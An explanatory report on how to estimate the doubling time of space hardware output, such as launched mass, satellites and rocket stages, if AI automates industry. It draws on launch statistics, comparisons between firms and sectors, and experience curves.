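# Estimating how fast space hardware output would double after AI automates industry

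## What a doubling time measures and how an extrapolation is built

Space hardware output means the rockets, engines, satellites and other spacecraft the world builds in a year. Some researchers who study advanced AI expect industry to grow far faster than it does today once machines can do the work people do now, because machines could then build more machines without waiting for new workers. If that happened and space hardware kept pace with the rest of industry, projects that look very remote at present rates, such as a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun or probes to other stars, might become possible within decades or less.

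These forecasts start with today's output and the output that some project needs. The forecaster works out how many times output has to double to get from one to the other, and how long each doubling takes. The arithmetic is easy, but choosing the inputs is hard. The first difficulty is that people use "doubling time" for quantities that grow at quite different speeds.

### Doubling time and growth rate

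The doubling time of a quantity is the time it takes to become twice as large. If a quantity grows in proportion to its own size, as money does at compound interest, its doubling time stays constant, and after t years it equals its starting size multiplied by e^(λt). Here λ is the growth rate, the continuous proportional increase per year. Setting e^(λT) equal to 2 gives the doubling time T:

T = ln 2 / λ ≈ 0.693 / λ

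In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates that a fully automated economy could grow at 0.59 or 0.95 per year, depending on how many hours a week its equipment runs. Dividing 0.693 by each rate gives a doubling time of 1.2 years for the lower rate and 9 months for the higher.

A continuous growth rate differs from the percentage rise over a year. A quantity growing at a continuous rate of 0.59 per year ends the year 80% larger, because what it adds in January is already contributing to growth by June. Dividing 70 by the annual percentage rise estimates doubling time well for bank interest, but here it gives ten and a half months when the true answer is fourteen.

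Real data usually come as two readings some years apart. The doubling time is the interval multiplied by 0.693 and divided by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the later reading to the earlier one. *Satellite statistics*, a running tally on astronomer Jonathan McDowell's site, Jonathan's Space Pages, lists 3,194 tonnes of payloads launched worldwide in 2025. An earlier edition of the site lists 2,539 tonnes for 2024. That is a rise of 26% in one year, or a doubling time of 3.0 years.

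The doubling time depends heavily on which years are compared. The world launched 2,908 payloads in 2023 and 4,526 in 2025, which gives a doubling time of 3.1 years. But 2023 was still the record year at the end of 2024, so the 2024 total was at most 2,908, and the doubling time from 2024 to 2025 was below 1.6 years. These results differ by a factor of two, so a forecaster can get a fast or a slow baseline from the same data by choosing different years.

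### Output per year and the stock in use

Yearly output is a flow. The stock is everything in working use at a given moment, and it changes each year by that year's output minus whatever retires. The two can take different times to double, as industrial robots show. *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), a release from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), reports that factories had 5 million robots in use in 2025, up 9%, and installed more than 600,000 that year, up 11%. Although those rates are similar, the stock had more than doubled in seven years, while yearly installations took about ten years to double, reaching 542,000 in 2024 (IFR, 2026). Installations in 2024 were 2% below the 2022 record, yet the stock still grew by 9%, as the federation's president pointed out in Evertiq's *Global robot demand in factories doubles over a decade* (2025). Even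 when output is flat, the stock keeps growing as long as more units are built than wear out.

Output and the stock of hardware have the same doubling time if output Q has grown at a steady rate λ for a long time and a fixed fraction δ of the stock is retired each year. The stock then equals Q / (λ + δ), which is a fixed multiple of output because λ and δ are constants.

This link breaks when the growth rate changes, which is the case that forecasts about AI are concerned with. Suppose there are 100 machines, industry builds 10 a year, and none are retired. If output then doubles every year, to 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320, the stock grows to 120, 160, 240, 400 and 720. In the first year of doubling, output rises by 100% but the stock rises by only 20%. Even in the fifth year, the stock grows by only 80%. Someone tracking the stock would therefore date the acceleration years later than someone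 tracking output.

How long the stock lags behind output depends on its size relative to a year's output. Aviation Week's *Global Orbital Launch Rate Jumped 25% in 2025* cites McDowell's figure of 14,300 active payloads in orbit at the end of 2025, a little over three years of launches at that year's pace. The robot stock equals about eight years of installations. Similar surges in production would therefore show up sooner in the number of working satellites than in the number of working robots.

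Forecasters also use cumulative output, the total ever built, because experience curves describe how unit cost tends to fall as that total grows. McDowell's all-time count of payloads grew by about 22% in 2025, which corresponds to a doubling time of three and a half years.

### Units, mass, power and money

Analysts can count space hardware in several ways, and each gives its own doubling time. Most figures below come from McDowell's tally, and the revenue figure is from The Journal of Space Commerce's *Record Launches and Broadband Growth Propel Global Space Economy to $429 Billion*.

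| Quantity | 2024 | 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US payloads, number | 2,269 | 3,720 | 1.4 years |
| US payloads, mass | 2,178 tonnes | 2,712 tonnes | 3.2 years |
| World payloads, mass | 2,539 tonnes | 3,194 tonnes | 3.0 years |
| Revenue from satellite ground equipment and navigation receivers | about $156 billion | $165 billion | 12 years |

The number of American payloads grew much faster than their total mass because the average payload shrank from 0.96 tonnes to 0.73. The growth rate of the number of payloads is the sum of the growth rates of mass (0.22 per year) and payloads per tonne (0.27), which is 0.49. If the average payload became larger again, mass would grow faster than the number of payloads. BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches 2025 Year in Review* reports that satellites under 1,200 kg made up 98% of spacecraft and 85% of the mass in 2025. The other 2%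 therefore weighed nearly nine times as much each, on average, so a few more of them can raise total mass noticeably while barely changing the number of spacecraft.

Power is the natural measure for solar collectors in space. If their total mass doubled every three years while engineers increased the watts per kilogram by 10% a year, power would double in 2.1 years.

Money is the most misleading measure. Most of the revenue in the table is for ground equipment, so it is a poor guide to rockets or satellites. Revenue from spacecraft sales would also mislead, because it would stay flat if the price of a satellite halved while the number sold doubled. Binder expects automation to lower prices enormously and so measures growth in physical output. The same reasoning favors projecting space hardware in units, tonnes or watts.

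### What "after AGI" assumes

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI smart enough to do the work humans can do, including physical work, at a competitive cost. Binder reasons that an AI able to do every remote job would already have mastered real-time control and spatial reasoning, and that industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century but have lacked a competent controller.

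Automation matters so much to growth because labour is the one input that factories cannot make. If a country doubled its factories today, it would have no workers for the new ones. Binder gives this as the reason the United States consumes about four-fifths of what it produces and spends most of the rest on replacing worn-out equipment. Once robots can do the jobs, factories can make their own workers, and an economy can keep reinvesting its output in new capacity for as long as materials and energy last.

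The assumption is strong, though slightly weaker than assuming that machines can do everything. Binder's growth rates depend mainly on automating manufacturing, construction, mining and utilities, so an economy could reach them while people still worked as doctors and babysitters. Binder also argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold, or a little over four doublings, before a shortage of workers limited it. The argument holds only if people who lose other jobs can learn the remaining tasks, and a rare skill in rocket building might be harder to learn.

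The growth that follows is called an industrial explosion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, describes it as an industrial base that grows through many doublings without being held back by human labour. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, divides the process into three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold. In the second, robots take over the manual work, including building robots and factories. The third is nanotechnology, in which very small machines assemble products and copy themselves quickly, much as bacteria reproduce faster than large animals. The tenfold gain from better-directed workers equals 3.3 doublings, but it happens only once, so it doesn't give a lasting doubling time. A careful projection would treat it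 as a higher starting level.

All of these projections are conditional on AGI arriving. Binder judged in August 2026 that existing systems were not close to AGI, and left open whether it would come in 2030 or 2050. Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is a podcast interview with Binder. Someone who reposted it on an effective altruism forum remarked that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right, and it applies to any projection that counts time from the day AGI arrives.

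### The steps of an extrapolation

With a constant doubling time, the whole calculation fits on two lines:

number of doublings n = log₂ (target level / starting level)

time to target = delay before growth begins + n × T

Suppose the target is a thousand times the mass that went to orbit in 2025, or about 3.2 million tonnes a year. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, so n is about ten. The increase takes 30 years at three years per doubling, which is roughly how fast world payload mass grew from 2024 to 2025. At one month per doubling, it takes 10 months.

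Errors in the starting and ending levels change the estimated time only slightly, because the number of doublings depends on the logarithm of their ratio. For example, BryceTech puts the spacecraft mass launched in 2025 at 2,700 tonnes, while McDowell's figure is 3,194 tonnes, or 18% higher. That difference is a quarter of a doubling, which takes nine months at the slow pace and about a week at the fast one. An error in the time per doubling matters more because it is multiplied by the number of doublings, which is ten.

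The delay needs its own term because an economy cannot start doubling at full speed on the first day. It has too few robots and machine tools, and too much of its equipment makes consumer goods. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2*, Binder models this changeover for the United States, measuring the economy's size by the output of electricity and other utilities. In the version that includes the cost of robots and computing and runs equipment at today's intensity, the first doubling takes 4.3 years, the next 1.9 and the one after that 1.5, with a long-run doubling time of 1.3 years. Ten doublings would take 13 years at the long-run pace, but about 17 with the slow start included. This one-time delay of nearly four years matters little in a 30-year projection, but if ten monthly doublings followed it, it would make up more than four-fifths of the total time.

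Binder calls a few years of slow adoption a rounding error compared with the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. That is fair when estimating time from today, but the delay can make up most of an estimate that starts from AGI.

The doubling time may also shrink along the way, in which case the forecaster adds up the unequal times instead of multiplying one fixed time by the number of doublings. Forethought's note has an example for humanoid robots. It starts from about 100,000 robots and ends at the most the Earth could power, which is 10^14 if each robot uses 100 watts and together they run on 5% of incoming sunlight. That is a billionfold increase, or 30 doublings, which would take 30 years at one year each. If the doubling time began at one year and halved after every three doublings, which is within the range Forethought considers likely, all 30 would take only six years. Forethought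 warns that factories and other equipment may improve more slowly than robots do, which would hold the whole process back. Rockets and satellites may likewise double more slowly than the robots that build them.

Physical limits cap the number of possible doublings. MacAskill and Moorhouse put humanity's energy production at roughly 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If energy use rose in step with output, a thousandfold expansion of all industry would need about a tenth of that sunlight. Just over 13 doublings would need all of it, and an economy that doubled every year would reach that point in just over 13 years. They estimate that solar farms in space could capture more than a billion times as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, which would allow some 30 more doublings.

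## Growth of the mass launched to orbit

The mass launched to orbit each year is the longest record of what the space industry delivers. It starts in 1957 with two Sputniks, which together weighed about 0.6 tonnes, and reaches 3,194 tonnes in 2025 by McDowell's count. Steady growth between those two points would mean a doubling every five and a half years, but the mass rose steeply for about 15 years, stayed level for more than 40, and began to climb again around 2020.

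### What the trackers count

*Space Activities in 2024* (McDowell, 2025) counts the mass of payloads but not of the rocket stages that carry them. It also leaves out satellites that never reached orbit because the launch failed. Its 2024 total of 2,537 tonnes includes 194 tonnes of crewed and cargo ships. BryceTech includes failed launches and estimates a spacecraft's mass when its owner does not publish it.

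The *Report on the Space Economy* by the European Space Agency (ESA, 2026) gives yearly totals with and without Starlink, the internet constellation that SpaceX builds, launches and operates. ESA's *Annual Space Environment Report* (2026) charts the mass of payloads separately from that of rocket bodies, the stages that reach orbit with them. An empty Falcon 9 upper stage weighs roughly 4 tonnes, so SpaceX's 165 Falcon flights in 2025 would add some 660 tonnes to a count that included stages.

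The Space Foundation, an American nonprofit, publishes lower estimates. Its estimate for 2022 is 973,000 kilograms (The Space Report, *Per Nation Mass Share of an Estimated 973,000 KG, 2022*). Its figure for 2024 is 1.9 million kilograms, which SatNews (2025) reports as a rise of 40%. BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches 2024 Year in Review* gives 2.2 million kilograms for 2024.

| Tonnes launched | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
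|---|---|---|---|---|
| McDowell | | | 2,539 | 3,194 |
| BryceTech | | | about 2,200 | 2,712 |
| ESA | | | about 2,080 | 2,730 |
| ESA, without Starlink | 518 | 460 | 617 | 824 |
| Space Foundation | 973 | about 1,360 | 1,900 | |

The highest estimate for 2024 is 34% above the lowest. Crewed and cargo ships could explain less than a third of that gap, so most of it probably comes from different guesses about satellite mass. The whole gap is only about 0.4 doublings.

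The definition of payload can distort growth estimates more for earlier decades. Jonathan's Space Pages counts each Space Shuttle orbiter as payload every time it flew, which explains the large totals from 1981 to 2011. An orbiter weighed nearly 80 tonnes empty and Shuttles reached orbit 134 times, so the orbiters account for over 10,000 tonnes, more than a fifth of McDowell's all-time total. Almost all of that mass returned to Earth within a few weeks. A trend fitted to the 1980s with the orbiters included would show rapid growth that had little to do with satellites.

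### Three periods of growth

Launched mass grew fastest in the early space age. According to the unsigned blog post *2023 Global Launched Mass*, the old peak came in 1974, and the 2023 total was almost three times as large. The post attributes the peak to Apollo and Skylab, though Skylab was launched in 1973. Using the Space Foundation's figure for 2023, the old peak was a little under 500 tonnes. Growing from 0.6 tonnes in 1957 to about 500 tonnes 17 years later takes 9.7 doublings, or one every 21 months.

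Most of that growth came from bigger payloads. The launch table that Space4Peace reposted lists 28 American and Soviet launches in 1958, and Accu's *The Space Race Report* gives a mid-1970s peak of around 130 a year. The number of launches therefore doubled only about every eight years, while the average payload rose from a few hundred kilograms to nearly 4 tonnes.

After the peak, growth stopped. ESA gives an average of about 500 tonnes a year over the past two decades, excluding Starlink, and 518 tonnes for 2022. The doubling time over those 48 years is a little over two centuries if the old peak was 450 tonnes, or nearly a thousand years if it was 500. These figures show only that the mass launched each year was roughly flat.

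The third period began around 2020. If 500 tonnes is a fair figure for 2019, when SpaceX had only just started to launch Starlink, mass rose more than sixfold in six years, doubling every 2.2 years. The number of payloads grew faster, from 500 to 4,526, doubling every 1.9 years. Growth has slowed within this period. The doubling time for mass was 2.1 years between 2022 and 2024 on the Space Foundation's numbers, and 3.0 years between 2024 and 2025 on McDowell's.

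Growth nearly stopped in 2026. BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches* (2026) lists 647 tonnes for the first quarter and 733 for the second, together only 6.5% more than in the first half of 2025. At that rate, mass would take 11 years to double. Jonathan's Space Pages had 2,121 tonnes for the year by late September. If the last quarter brings the same share of the annual total as it did in 2025, the site's total for 2026 will be around 2,970 tonnes, 7% less than the year before. BryceTech calls the second-quarter dip a modest fluctuation. It may be right, since half a year of data cannot establish a new trend, but the slowdown makes the three-year doubling time look optimistic as a description of current growth.

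### SpaceX, Starlink and everyone else

SpaceX's rockets carried 82% of the mass that BryceTech counted in 2025. Fortune (2026), citing the company's prospectus, reports a share above 80% in every year since 2023. Much of this mass was SpaceX's own Starlink satellites, which made up 70% of all mass launched in 2025 and a similar share in the two years before, according to ESA.

Excluding Starlink, the mass launched to orbit was 465 tonnes in 2021 and 460 tonnes in 2023, so the flat period outside Starlink lasted at least until 2023. The mass then rose to 824 tonnes in 2025. Its doubling time was 4.8 years from 2021 to 2025 but 2.4 years from 2023 to 2025, which is slightly faster growth than the total had in 2025. Two years of growth from a low starting point are weak evidence, but they suggest that the recent rise is no longer due only to Starlink.

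Data from the first two quarters of 2026 support the same conclusion. SpaceX carried 556 tonnes in the first quarter, according to BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches Q1 2026* (2026), and 491 tonnes in the second, when its share fell to 67%. Its half-year total was 6% below half of its 2025 total. All other launchers together carried 333 tonnes over the same six months, 37% above half of their 2025 total. World mass barely changed because their quick growth roughly offset the small decline at SpaceX.

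Starlink's share of the space industry looks far smaller by value than by mass. ESA estimates that Starlink accounted for 4% of the value of satellite manufacturing in 2025 and 19% of the value of launches, while governments and other public customers paid for 80% of the two markets combined.

### Demand, price and the capacity to build

Mass reaches orbit only when somebody wants something there and can pay to launch it, so the series doesn't measure how much hardware the industry can make. Accu shows launches falling from about 130 a year in the mid-1970s to between 60 and 90 a year from 2000 to 2015. The United States and Russia could still build rockets, but their governments ordered fewer because the Cold War was over.

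SpaceX made launches cheaper by landing and reflying its boosters, which also let the number of flights grow faster than the number of rockets built. With Starlink, it became its own largest customer. By the end of 2025 the network had 8.9 million subscribers, ESA reports, and SpaceX's connectivity business took in $11.4 billion that year. Without those subscribers, SpaceX would have launched far less mass with the same factories and launch pads.

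Demand of this kind can also level off. Starlink had about 9,300 satellites in orbit at the end of 2025. If each lasts five years, SpaceX needs to launch about 1,900 a year to keep the network at that size, and it launched 3,169 in 2025. If it stopped expanding the network, it would launch about 40% fewer Starlink satellites a year, even with the same machines and workers. According to the summary of BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches Q2 2026* (2026), quarterly totals now follow the schedules of a handful of constellations more closely than overall demand for launches.

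Launch capacity limits how much mass can reach orbit, and it depends on launch sites as well as factories. ESA describes launch sites as a critical bottleneck, with a quarter of the world's 2025 launches leaving from Cape Canaveral Space Force Station alone. Automation after AGI could raise capacity and lower the price of a launch, but anyone projecting growth still has to identify customers for the extra mass.

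### How earlier extrapolations fared

A forecaster in the early 1970s who expected the mass launched to orbit to keep doubling every 21 months would have predicted about 15 million tonnes a year by 2000. The actual figure was a few hundred tonnes, about 15 doublings lower. Extrapolating the number of launches, which had grown more slowly, would have been safer, but it would still have predicted about 1,200 launches in 2000, when there were fewer than 100.

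Official plans were little more accurate. In the early 1970s NASA planned for around 60 Space Shuttle flights a year, each able to lift close to 30 tonnes, or about 1,800 tonnes a year. The Shuttles flew 135 times in 30 years, averaging four and a half flights a year and never exceeding nine. Preparing an orbiter to fly again took months of skilled work, and the payloads expected to fill 60 flights a year never appeared.

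Extending a trend can just as easily give a forecast that is too low. By 2015 the mass launched each year had been roughly flat for four decades, and extending that trend would reasonably have given 500 tonnes for 2025. The actual figure was about six times higher. This forecast misses by 2.7 doublings, far less than the 1970s one, partly because it covers only ten years. It also rests on a much longer record, but that record gave no sign that a new customer and a cheaper rocket were about to arrive together.

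Short-range forecasts by insiders can fail too. According to Asianet Newsable, Elon Musk expected in 2025 that SpaceX would deliver more than 95% of the world's payload mass once Starship, its giant new rocket, was flying often with real cargo. He expected that to happen in 2026, but Starship was late, and SpaceX's share in the first half of that year was 76%.

These cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but in each one the trend broke because of something outside the data series, such as the end of a superpower race or a vehicle that was hard to reuse.

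### To 2035, 2050 and a million satellites

The table extends McDowell's 2025 total at the pace of different windows.

| Window that sets the pace | Doubling time | Tonnes in 2035 | Tonnes in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 to the 1974 peak | 1.7 years | 170,000 | 64 million |
| 2019 to 2025 | 2.2 years | 70,000 | 7.2 million |
| 2024 to 2025 | 3.0 years | 32,000 | 990,000 |
| 2021 to 2025, without Starlink | 4.8 years | 13,000 | 114,000 |
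| First half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | 11 years | 6,000 | 15,000 |
| 1974 peak to 2025 | 19 years | 4,600 | 7,900 |

Even among windows that begin in 2019 or later, the projections differ by a factor of 12 for 2035 and nearly 500 for 2050. The growth in the faster rows also implicitly depends on a large fall in launch prices. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) puts the present cost of reaching orbit at roughly $1,500 per kilogram. At that price, launching 7.2 million tonnes a year would cost about $11 trillion annually, over 9% of world output in 2025. At $50 per kilogram, which Forethought associates with a Starship that can fly as many times as today's Falcon boosters, it would cost $360 billion a year, which a rich economy could conceivably pay.

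SpaceX has proposed the largest plan. In early 2026 it asked the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses American satellites, for permission to operate up to one million satellites as solar-powered data centres. Forethought assumes that orbital data centres would last five years, as Starlink satellites do, so SpaceX would have to launch 200,000 a year to keep a million working. At 0.6 tonnes each, the average for Starlink satellites launched in 2025, that comes to 120,000 tonnes a year, or 5.2 doublings from the 2025 level. Satellites full of computers and radiators may well be heavier. At 2 tonnes each, the total would be 400,000 tonnes a year, or 7.0 doublings, and at 5 tonnes each it would be 8.3 doublings.

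The pace of growth again matters more than the satellite's mass. For the 0.6-tonne version, the mass launched worldwide would reach the required level in 2037 at the 2019–2025 pace, in 2041 if launched mass doubled every three years, and in the 2080s at the pace of early 2026. Increasing the satellite's mass from 0.6 to 2 tonnes delays the 2037 date by only four years.

The filing is weak evidence of which pace to expect, because it requests permission up to a limit and does not commit SpaceX to launching anything. Such requests cost far less than satellites. ESA notes that China applied for frequencies and orbits for more than 200,000 satellites in December 2025, a year in which the whole world launched about 4,500. Kulu (2024), who has tracked commercial constellations since 2016 and lists over 400 of them, concluded that most are not happening at the size or on the dates announced, because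 the market is too small or each satellite earns too little. Starlink is the major exception, but it would have to grow about a hundredfold to match the number in the filing.

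## Why firms, product lines and whole sectors double at different speeds

SpaceX launched 120 Starlink satellites in 2019 and 3,169 in 2025, doubling every 1.3 years. Over the same period, the number of payloads launched by everyone else rose from about 380 to 1,357, doubling every 3.3 years, and the world total doubled every 1.9 years. Over another ten years, output would grow about 230-fold at Starlink's pace, 40-fold at the world's and 8-fold at everyone else's, so a forecaster has to choose which trend to extend.

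### Two lines in one sector

Suppose a sector builds 100 units a year. Mature product lines make 90 of them and grow 5% a year, while a new line makes 10 and doubles every year. The sector's growth over the first year is the average of the two rates, weighted by their shares of output:

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 100% = 14.5%

At that pace the sector would double in about five years. But the new line's share rises every year, which pulls the average up.

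| Year | Mature lines | New line | Sector | Growth over the past year | Doubling time at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 100 | | |
| 1 | 94.5 | 20 | 114.5 | 14.5% | 5.1 years |
| 2 | 99 | 40 | 139 | 22% | 3.5 years |
| 3 | 104 | 80 | 184 | 32% | 2.5 years |
| 5 | 115 | 320 | 435 | 61% | 1.4 years |
| 8 | 133 | 2,560 | 2,693 | 91% | 1.1 years |

The sector reaches 200 units after 3.2 years, and its next doubling takes 1.6 years. By the eighth year, the new line makes 95% of the sector's units, so the sector doubles almost as fast as the line.

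After ten years the sector makes about 10,400 units. Extending its first-year growth rate gives a forecast of only 390, while applying the new line's growth rate to the whole sector gives 102,400. The second forecast is more accurate about dates than about output. It is at most ten times too high, which is 3.3 doublings, so it is never more than 3.3 years early. The first forecast falls further behind every year.

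All this assumes that the new line keeps doubling. If it stopped at 80 units in the third year, the sector would grow by only 3% in the fourth and would make 227 units in the tenth, well below the forecast of 390.

### Why a fast firm pulls ahead

A small starting base accounts for much of the difference in doubling times. SpaceX flew only two batches of Starlink satellites in 2019, but in 2020 it flew 14 batches of about 60 satellites each, or roughly 840 in all. Starting the count in 2020 instead of 2019 lengthens Starlink's doubling time from 1.3 years to 2.6. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) gives a similar warning about humanoid robots, whose output doubles every six months but from a tiny base.

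The table compares each firm's product with its sector over the same years.

| Quantity | Period | Firm | World | World without the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites (Starlink) | 2019–2025 | 1.3 years | 1.9 years | 3.3 years |
| Orbital launches (Falcon) | 2023–2025 | 2.6 years | 3.6 years | 5.8 years |
| Orbital launches (Falcon) | 2024–2025 | 3.3 years | 3.1 years | 2.9 years |
| Satellite mass (Starlink) | 2024–2025 | 2.6 years | 2.5 years | 2.4 years |

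The 2025 satellite count comes from Jonathan's Space Pages, and the masses come from ESA's yearly totals with and without Starlink. The news site Newser lists 96 Falcon flights in 2023, 134 in 2024 and 165 in 2025. World launch totals for 2023 and 2024 come from Universe Magazine's *Confirmation of space trends*, and the 2025 total of 324 comes from AIAA's *SpaceX and China Power Record-Breaking Year for Orbital Launches* (2026). The 2025 total excludes five Starship test flights, so the 2023 total here also excludes two, leaving 221.

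Over two years Falcon grew faster than the launch industry, but in 2025 the rest of the industry grew slightly faster than Falcon. Starlink's lead also disappeared that year when measured by mass. A comparison based only on 2025 would therefore not have shown the firm growing faster than its sector.

A firm can also grow faster than its sector by gaining market share. Its growth rate is the sector's growth rate plus the growth rate of its share. From 2023 to 2025, Falcon flights grew at a continuous rate of 0.27 per year, of which 0.19 was growth in world launches and 0.08 was growth in Falcon's share, from 43% to 51%. If both rates continued, Falcon would make every launch in the world by 2034. The rise from 51% to 100% would add less than one doubling to its flights, and after that Falcon could grow no faster than the sector.

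Firms often gain share by taking customers from rivals, which adds nothing to the sector's output. In the worked example, if half of the new line's extra units replaced mature ones, the sector would grow 9.5% in the first year instead of 14.5%. Falcon seems to have taken few flights from rivals. Other launchers flew 125 times in both 2023 and 2024 and 159 times in 2025, so their total did not fall, though some might have flown more without SpaceX.

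New product lines also tend to follow an S-shaped curve, growing slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off. Newser's series of Falcon rocket flights begins with 25 in 2020 and 31 in 2021. Flights nearly doubled to 61 in 2022, and growth then slowed to 57%, 40% and 23% in the next three years. The number fell in 2026, with 128 flights by the end of November, a pace of about 140 for the year.

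Production limits probably don't explain the slowdown. SpaceX's launch chief, Kiko Dontchev, said the company had cut its 2025 target from 170 flights to 165 for business and scheduling reasons (Spaceflight Now, 2025). Starburst's *Global orbital launches hit record high in 2025* anticipated a peak in Falcon 9 flights as SpaceX moved missions to Starship. If Starship succeeds, SpaceX and the sector could both keep growing while Falcon declines. A long run of sector growth often consists of several product growth curves, each starting before the last one has flattened.

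Studying only the firms that survived overstates growth, whichever years are chosen. Suppose ten new firms each build one rocket a year, and three years later nine have closed and the tenth builds eight a year. The survivor doubled its output every year, while the group's output fell from ten to eight. Forecasters study SpaceX because it succeeded, and they rarely study the many planned constellations that never reached their announced size. A fairer sample would include every firm that entered the market in a given period.

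### Flights, upper stages and boosters

Even within one firm, the doubling time depends on which item is counted. SpaceX usually reuses a Falcon 9's booster, or first stage, but each upper stage flies only once. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share offering, reports about 650 orbital launches up to March 2026, more than 540 of them on a rocket that had flown before.

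Behind the Black's *SpaceX launches 29 more Starlink satellites* (2026) roughly tallies the boosters that first flew each year. It lists eight for 2025, or about one for every 20 launches. It lists four for 2020, but the actual number was five. The engine figures below follow from the rocket's design, which has nine engines on each booster and one on each upper stage.

| Falcon 9 item | 2020 | 2025 | Doubling time |
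|---|---|---|---|
| Orbital flights | 25 | 165 | 1.8 years |
| New upper stages flown | 25 | 165 | 1.8 years |
| Engines on new stages | 70 | 237 | 2.8 years |
| New boosters flown | 5 | 8 | 7.4 years |

Flights and upper stages grow together because each flight uses up one upper stage. The booster doubling time is uncertain, because one booster more or less in 2020 would change it by years and because boosters first fly a little after they are made. For example, SpaceX had tested one booster by mid-2025 but had not yet flown it (NASASpaceflight, 2025). Still, booster production clearly grew far more slowly than flights. About three-quarters of the growth in flights, measured in doublings, came from flying each booster more often.

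Reuse can't supply that growth forever. In 2025, SpaceX flew about 21 times for each new booster, and it designs the boosters for up to 40 flights. Reaching 40 flights per new booster would add slightly less than one doubling. To grow further, SpaceX would have to build more boosters or make them last longer.

Forethought's report on data centres in space puts Falcon 9 production at about 25 rockets in 2020 and 165 in 2025. Those figures are flight counts, which are a fair estimate of upper stages built, but SpaceX built far fewer than 165 complete rockets in 2025.

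The mistake matters a great deal if someone extends the trend. If production started at 165 and grew as fast as flights did, it would reach about 7,200 complete rockets a year in 2035. If it started at eight boosters and grew as fast as booster output did, it would reach about 20 a year. The first projection is about 350 times the second, because a starting level 21 times higher is multiplied by a factor of 17 from faster growth.

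This matters less in Forethought's own scenarios, where most launches reuse the same vehicles. Forethought uses the Falcon figures, along with Boeing's airliner output, to estimate how many Starships a factory might build. The top of its fast range is 20 a month, or 240 a year, which is 30 times the number of new boosters SpaceX had in 2025 and about one and a half times the number of upper stages. But the slow scenario needs only 18 Starships by 2031, and the fast one needs at least 48 by early 2028.

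Eight boosters a year is also a poor estimate of what SpaceX could build. In 2017 it introduced 13 new boosters for 18 flights. It now introduces fewer, mostly because each booster flies so often that it needs few new ones. Space Explored (2025) counted only 18 active boosters for more than 100 launches a year.

### Choosing a baseline

The baseline should count the item the question is about, across everyone who has to supply it. Estimates of mass reaching orbit should use flights and payload per flight worldwide. Estimates of factory space, materials or labour should use newly built stages and engines, because a reused booster needs refurbishment but is not built again. A fast-growing firm is the right comparison for how quickly one factory programme might expand once it has a working product and a buyer. The firm's growth should preferably be measured over several years and from a base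 that is no longer tiny. The sector is a better guide to when world output will reach a given level, with fast- and slow-growing product lines projected separately and then added.

The argument for using a fast firm's growth rate is that it shows how fast production could grow if demand were strong. A sector's average is a poor guide to this because it includes firms with no new product and governments that don't want to launch more. AI could also spread the best firm's methods much faster than rivals copy them now. And whole sectors have sometimes grown as fast as the fastest firms. Denain and Rivière estimate that American fighter production rose 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War, doubling every eight months.

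The argument for using the sector is that a single firm can expand by drawing on other companies. SpaceX can hire their engineers and buy metal from suppliers for whom the order is small, but if every rocket builder doubled at once, the suppliers would have to grow too. The fighter programme relied on converted car factories, but an economy in which all production is growing has no idle industry to convert. Denain and Rivière also note that wartime output of this kind dropped sharply once the demand ended.

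For space hardware after AGI, fast-growing firms are probably the better guide to doubling times at first, and the wider economy is the better guide later. The space economy's revenue is $429 billion, about 0.4% of world output. That share could grow to 10% before space had to compete seriously with the rest of the economy for materials and machines, which would allow nearly five doublings on top of the whole economy's growth. Rockets and satellites earn only part of that revenue, so they could double more times.

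## Experience curves for rockets and satellites

Doubling times taken from past data could shrink after automation. Manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to build a product as they make more of it, and an automated industry could use the savings to build more machines. How much doubling times shrink depends on the learning rate, the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative output doubles.

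### Wright's law

Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, described the pattern in 1936 from the cost of building aeroplanes. In the form most analysts now use, Wright's law is

c(X) = c₁ × X^(−b)

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

where c₁ is the cost of the first unit, X is the number built so far and b is a constant. A learning rate of 15% corresponds to b = 0.234.

Suppose the first satellite of a new design costs $10 million. At a 15% learning rate, the second costs $8.5 million, the fourth $7.2 million and the thousandth about $2 million. The next 15% reduction takes another 1,000 satellites, and the one after that 2,000. Unit costs therefore fall more and more slowly for a firm that builds the same number every year, but fall by 15% a year for a firm whose cumulative output doubles annually.

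Wright's version of the experience curve gives the average cost of all units built so far, not the cost of the latest unit. In a long production run with a 15% learning rate, the latest unit costs about 23% less than the average. Confusing the two versions gives the wrong cost level but the right rate of decline.

### Rates for satellites, engines and launches

Aerospace cost estimators often assume a 15% learning rate. Su, Yang and Sweeting (2026), in *Competition, Procurement and Learning-by-Doing in the Space Launch Industry*, take that figure from NASA because they have no data on launch companies' costs. Their model of the American launch market fits prices and launch numbers about equally well with no cost learning. The 267 government launches they study, from 2002 to 2023, therefore can't show whether 15% is right.

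For satellites, Brown and Anderson's *Learning Rate Sensitivity Model* (2018) repeats guidelines from a 1994 study: learning rates of 5% for runs of up to ten units, 10% for 11 to 50, and 15% for 50 or more. Most space programmes had built fewer than five copies of anything, and some showed no learning. Their workers got little practice, often with long gaps between units, and there was little reason to invest in cheaper methods. For components, the *Space Solar Power Review* (1982) gives learning rates of 10% for rocket engines and 12–15% for structures and mechanical parts.

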